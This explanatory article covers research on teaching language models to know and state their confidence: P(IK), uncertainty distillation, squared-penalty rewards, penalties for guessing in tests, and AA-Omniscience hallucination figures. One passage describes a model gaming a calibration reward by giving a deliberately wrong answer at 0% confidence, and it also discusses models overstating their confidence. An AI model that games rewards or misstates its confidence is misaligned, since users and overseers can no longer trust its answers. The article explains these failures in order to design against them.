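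Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. This is probably because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible, which limits how much it can gain from checking its own answers.

### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires a proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small component that outputs one probability at the end of the question, and fine-tuned the whole network with a cross-entropy loss. For this question, the loss is lowest when the output is 20/30, or 67%.

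These labels record whether the model succeeded but don't contain the answer, so the training provides information about the model's abilities without adding the missing facts. The original model can keep answering the questions with the same accuracy.

The table gives AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model. The target was whether more than half of its samples were right.

| Task | Training on trivia only | Training on the first four tasks |
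|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A model trained only on trivia could thus rank arithmetic problems very well and the other new tasks somewhat better than chance, but its calibration transferred less well. On story completion, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored. On school mathematics, which was new to both versions, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident and the other was overconfident.

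P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although the training used questions without source passages. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

A model could do well at this task just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different collections of text. They looked at trivia questions that only one model answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the 650 questions that only A got right, and 40.8% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions that only B got right, and 40.9% on those that only A got right.

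The differences are in the right direction but small. When the researchers trained each model to predict A's successes, B did as well as A, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. B predicted its own successes better than A did, at 0.872 against 0.846. Much of what P(IK) captures therefore seems to be general difficulty, with a modest contribution from knowledge specific to the model. Only the model-specific part is self-knowledge, though both help a user decide when to check an answer.

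### Teaching a model to state the share of its samples

The spread of a model's answers can also serve as training data. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used it to teach models to state their confidence in a single reply:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and group the answers by meaning.
2. Use the answer key to convert each answer's share of the samples into a frequency. If answers with a 90% share are right only 70% of the time, 90% becomes 70%.
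3. Translate the result into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", attach the phrase to the answer, and fine-tune the model on these examples.

The second step is needed because the spread is not already calibrated. The method teaches the model a version of its spread corrected against the answer key.

The researchers tested it on two post-trained models, using exam questions from MMLU and questions about social situations from SocialIQA. "Before" means they simply asked the untrained model to state its confidence.

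| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 63.7% | 60.1% | 0.587 | 0.693 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 61.3% | 53.2% | 0.548 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 72.1% | 71.2% | 0.539 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 68.5% | 65.3% | 0.545 | 0.784 |

In all four cases the models became better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones while getting fewer right, so more knowledge can't explain the improvement. Hager and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, which is fair for Ministral on SocialIQA but not for Llama's eight-point drop on MMLU. Accuracy may have fallen because the training examples can include wrong answers labelled with low confidence. These may teach the model to express doubt, but they also train it to write wrong answers.

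The models' most confident answers were right 76% to 83% of the time. If these answers came from the top fifth of the confidence scale, at least 80% of them should have been right, so some overconfidence remained.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nothing a model states about its confidence affects that reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after its answer and use this reward instead:

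reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the average result for four stated confidences, with an absolute penalty, |q − c|, for comparison.

| Stated confidence | Average squared penalty | Average reward | Average absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
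| 80% | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With the squared penalty, the model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The absolute penalty, though it looks just as reasonable, would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

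A model that can choose its answer could also avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. If the reward consisted only of the squared penalty, this would earn 0, while the honest answer in the example would earn −0.24. Adding a point for a right answer removes this incentive. A model that reports its confidence honestly then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

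Damani and colleagues prove that their expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly. They also show that a logarithmic penalty would not guarantee this. With that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would get an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Pretraining can use a logarithmic penalty safely because the text fixes the next token, so the model can't swap it for one that is easier to predict.

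### Accuracy and calibration under the new reward

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. Before training, they removed none, one or both of the two passages needed to answer each question. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with the ordinary reward. They also fine-tuned a separate network on that copy's graded answers to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

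The columns for other questions are averages over six sets that the models had not trained on.

| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from separate network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
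| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward and the new one produced almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA but very different confidence figures. A calibration error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.50, is what we would expect from a model that claims nearly 100% confidence in every answer. The separate network is even clearer evidence that accuracy and calibration can change independently, because it lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.07 without changing the answering model.

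Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the new one, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.9% and 72.7%. A variant that began with supervised fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty had a calibration error of 0.08. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, so a poorly chosen method of teaching confidence can weaken a model's other abilities.

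The model trained with the new reward was also prompted to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, but most of the benefit did not depend on this analysis. Without it, the model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. The same prompt lowered the error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The task is easier on HotpotQA than it would be for facts in memory, because when the researchers removed a passage, the model could notice from the prompt that something was missing. The six other sets included TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which give no such clue, and the average error across the six was still 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in rival answers could also add up to more than 100%, though only one could be right.

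Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, train a model with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is the reward Damani and colleagues use, multiplied out. On factual questions, accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, 88.6% of the model's errors came with a confidence above 70%. Afterwards, only 3.9% did.

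A model could achieve such a low calibration error by always stating 36%, but its Brier score would then be 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence must also have separated right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues argue that training sharpened a signal already in the network. When the untrained model wrote its confidence, its activations favoured high figures whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, these activations were ordered more consistently from low confidence to high, while the network's other representations had changed little. These findings fit their account but don't show whether the signal reflects the spread of the model's own answers, the general difficulty of the question or something else.

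They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, so that another program could search for documents. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, leaving the marker out gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 57%. The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%.

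Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably because the model learned to finish its replies rather than because it gained knowledge. Before training, it completed the required answer line only 59% of the time, while after training it almost always did. Among completed answers, accuracy was roughly 30% before training and 29% after.

*RL-ARC* (2026) also combines a reward for right answers with the squared penalty, and takes into account the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

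### Do tests reward guessing?

Even if training can teach a model to recognise doubtful answers, developers need a reason to let it decline to give them. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give developers a reason not to. A test that measures accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right scores better on average than declining.

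Subtracting points for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k).

The break-even confidence is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point, 75% when it loses 3 and 90% when it loses 9. At a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Kalai and colleagues want ordinary test instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can decide whether its confidence is high enough to answer.

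The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A more serious difficulty is that test scores don't train models by themselves. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and their argument depends on developers choosing training methods that raise scores. Experiments by Damani and colleagues support the part about training, since a model rewarded only for right answers ended up expressing certainty about nearly everything. The experiments don't show how much of the guessing by commercial models comes from developers trying to raise test scores.

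Penalties also help only if a model's confidence is a usable guide to its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time will answer when the penalty is 3 points, and will lose points on average. No single penalty suits every purpose, because a wrong answer does far more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Stating the penalty in the instructions solves this in principle, but the model then has to answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold that the penalty implies. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 followed a threshold only loosely when researchers gave them one.

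### How much models know and how often they guess

One prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises errors. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and launched with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

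Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. The third is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

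The table shows results per 100 questions. The published figures don't include the number of wrong answers, the 2025 net scores, Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate or Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, but these can be calculated from the other scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 0 |
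| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 54 |

The 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so progress since 2025 is larger than the table suggests. By mid-November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

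GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than either, but it also guessed much less often. At launch, only three models had a net score above zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten or tied the rest. The score is flawed in ranking such a program so high, but the comparison is still a fair criticism of the models.

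Claude Fable 5.1 had a far higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the answers it gave were wrong less often. If we ignore partial answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. The two models gave the same number of wrong answers per 100 questions, but Fable gave many more right ones.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows its limits either. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its rate is 100%, because all 40 questions it didn't get right were answered wrongly rather than declined. If it now declines half the questions at random, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and its rate drops to 20/70, or 29%. It has learned nothing about its limits, and its net score (right minus wrong) has fallen from 20 to 10. The rate also counts every wrong answer as a failure to admit ignorance, including those the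 model would repeat in every sample because it had learned a misconception.

Gemini 4 Carbon must have declined mainly the questions it would have gotten wrong. About 93% of the answers it gave were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have been able to get about 93% of the whole test right, but the best model at the time reached 68%. Unlike the experiments with a single starting model, a comparison of finished models from different companies can't show whether training for calibration produced this ability.

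Fable 5.1 still answered more questions correctly, but which model is more useful depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, Fable leads Carbon by 68 points to 59. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one.
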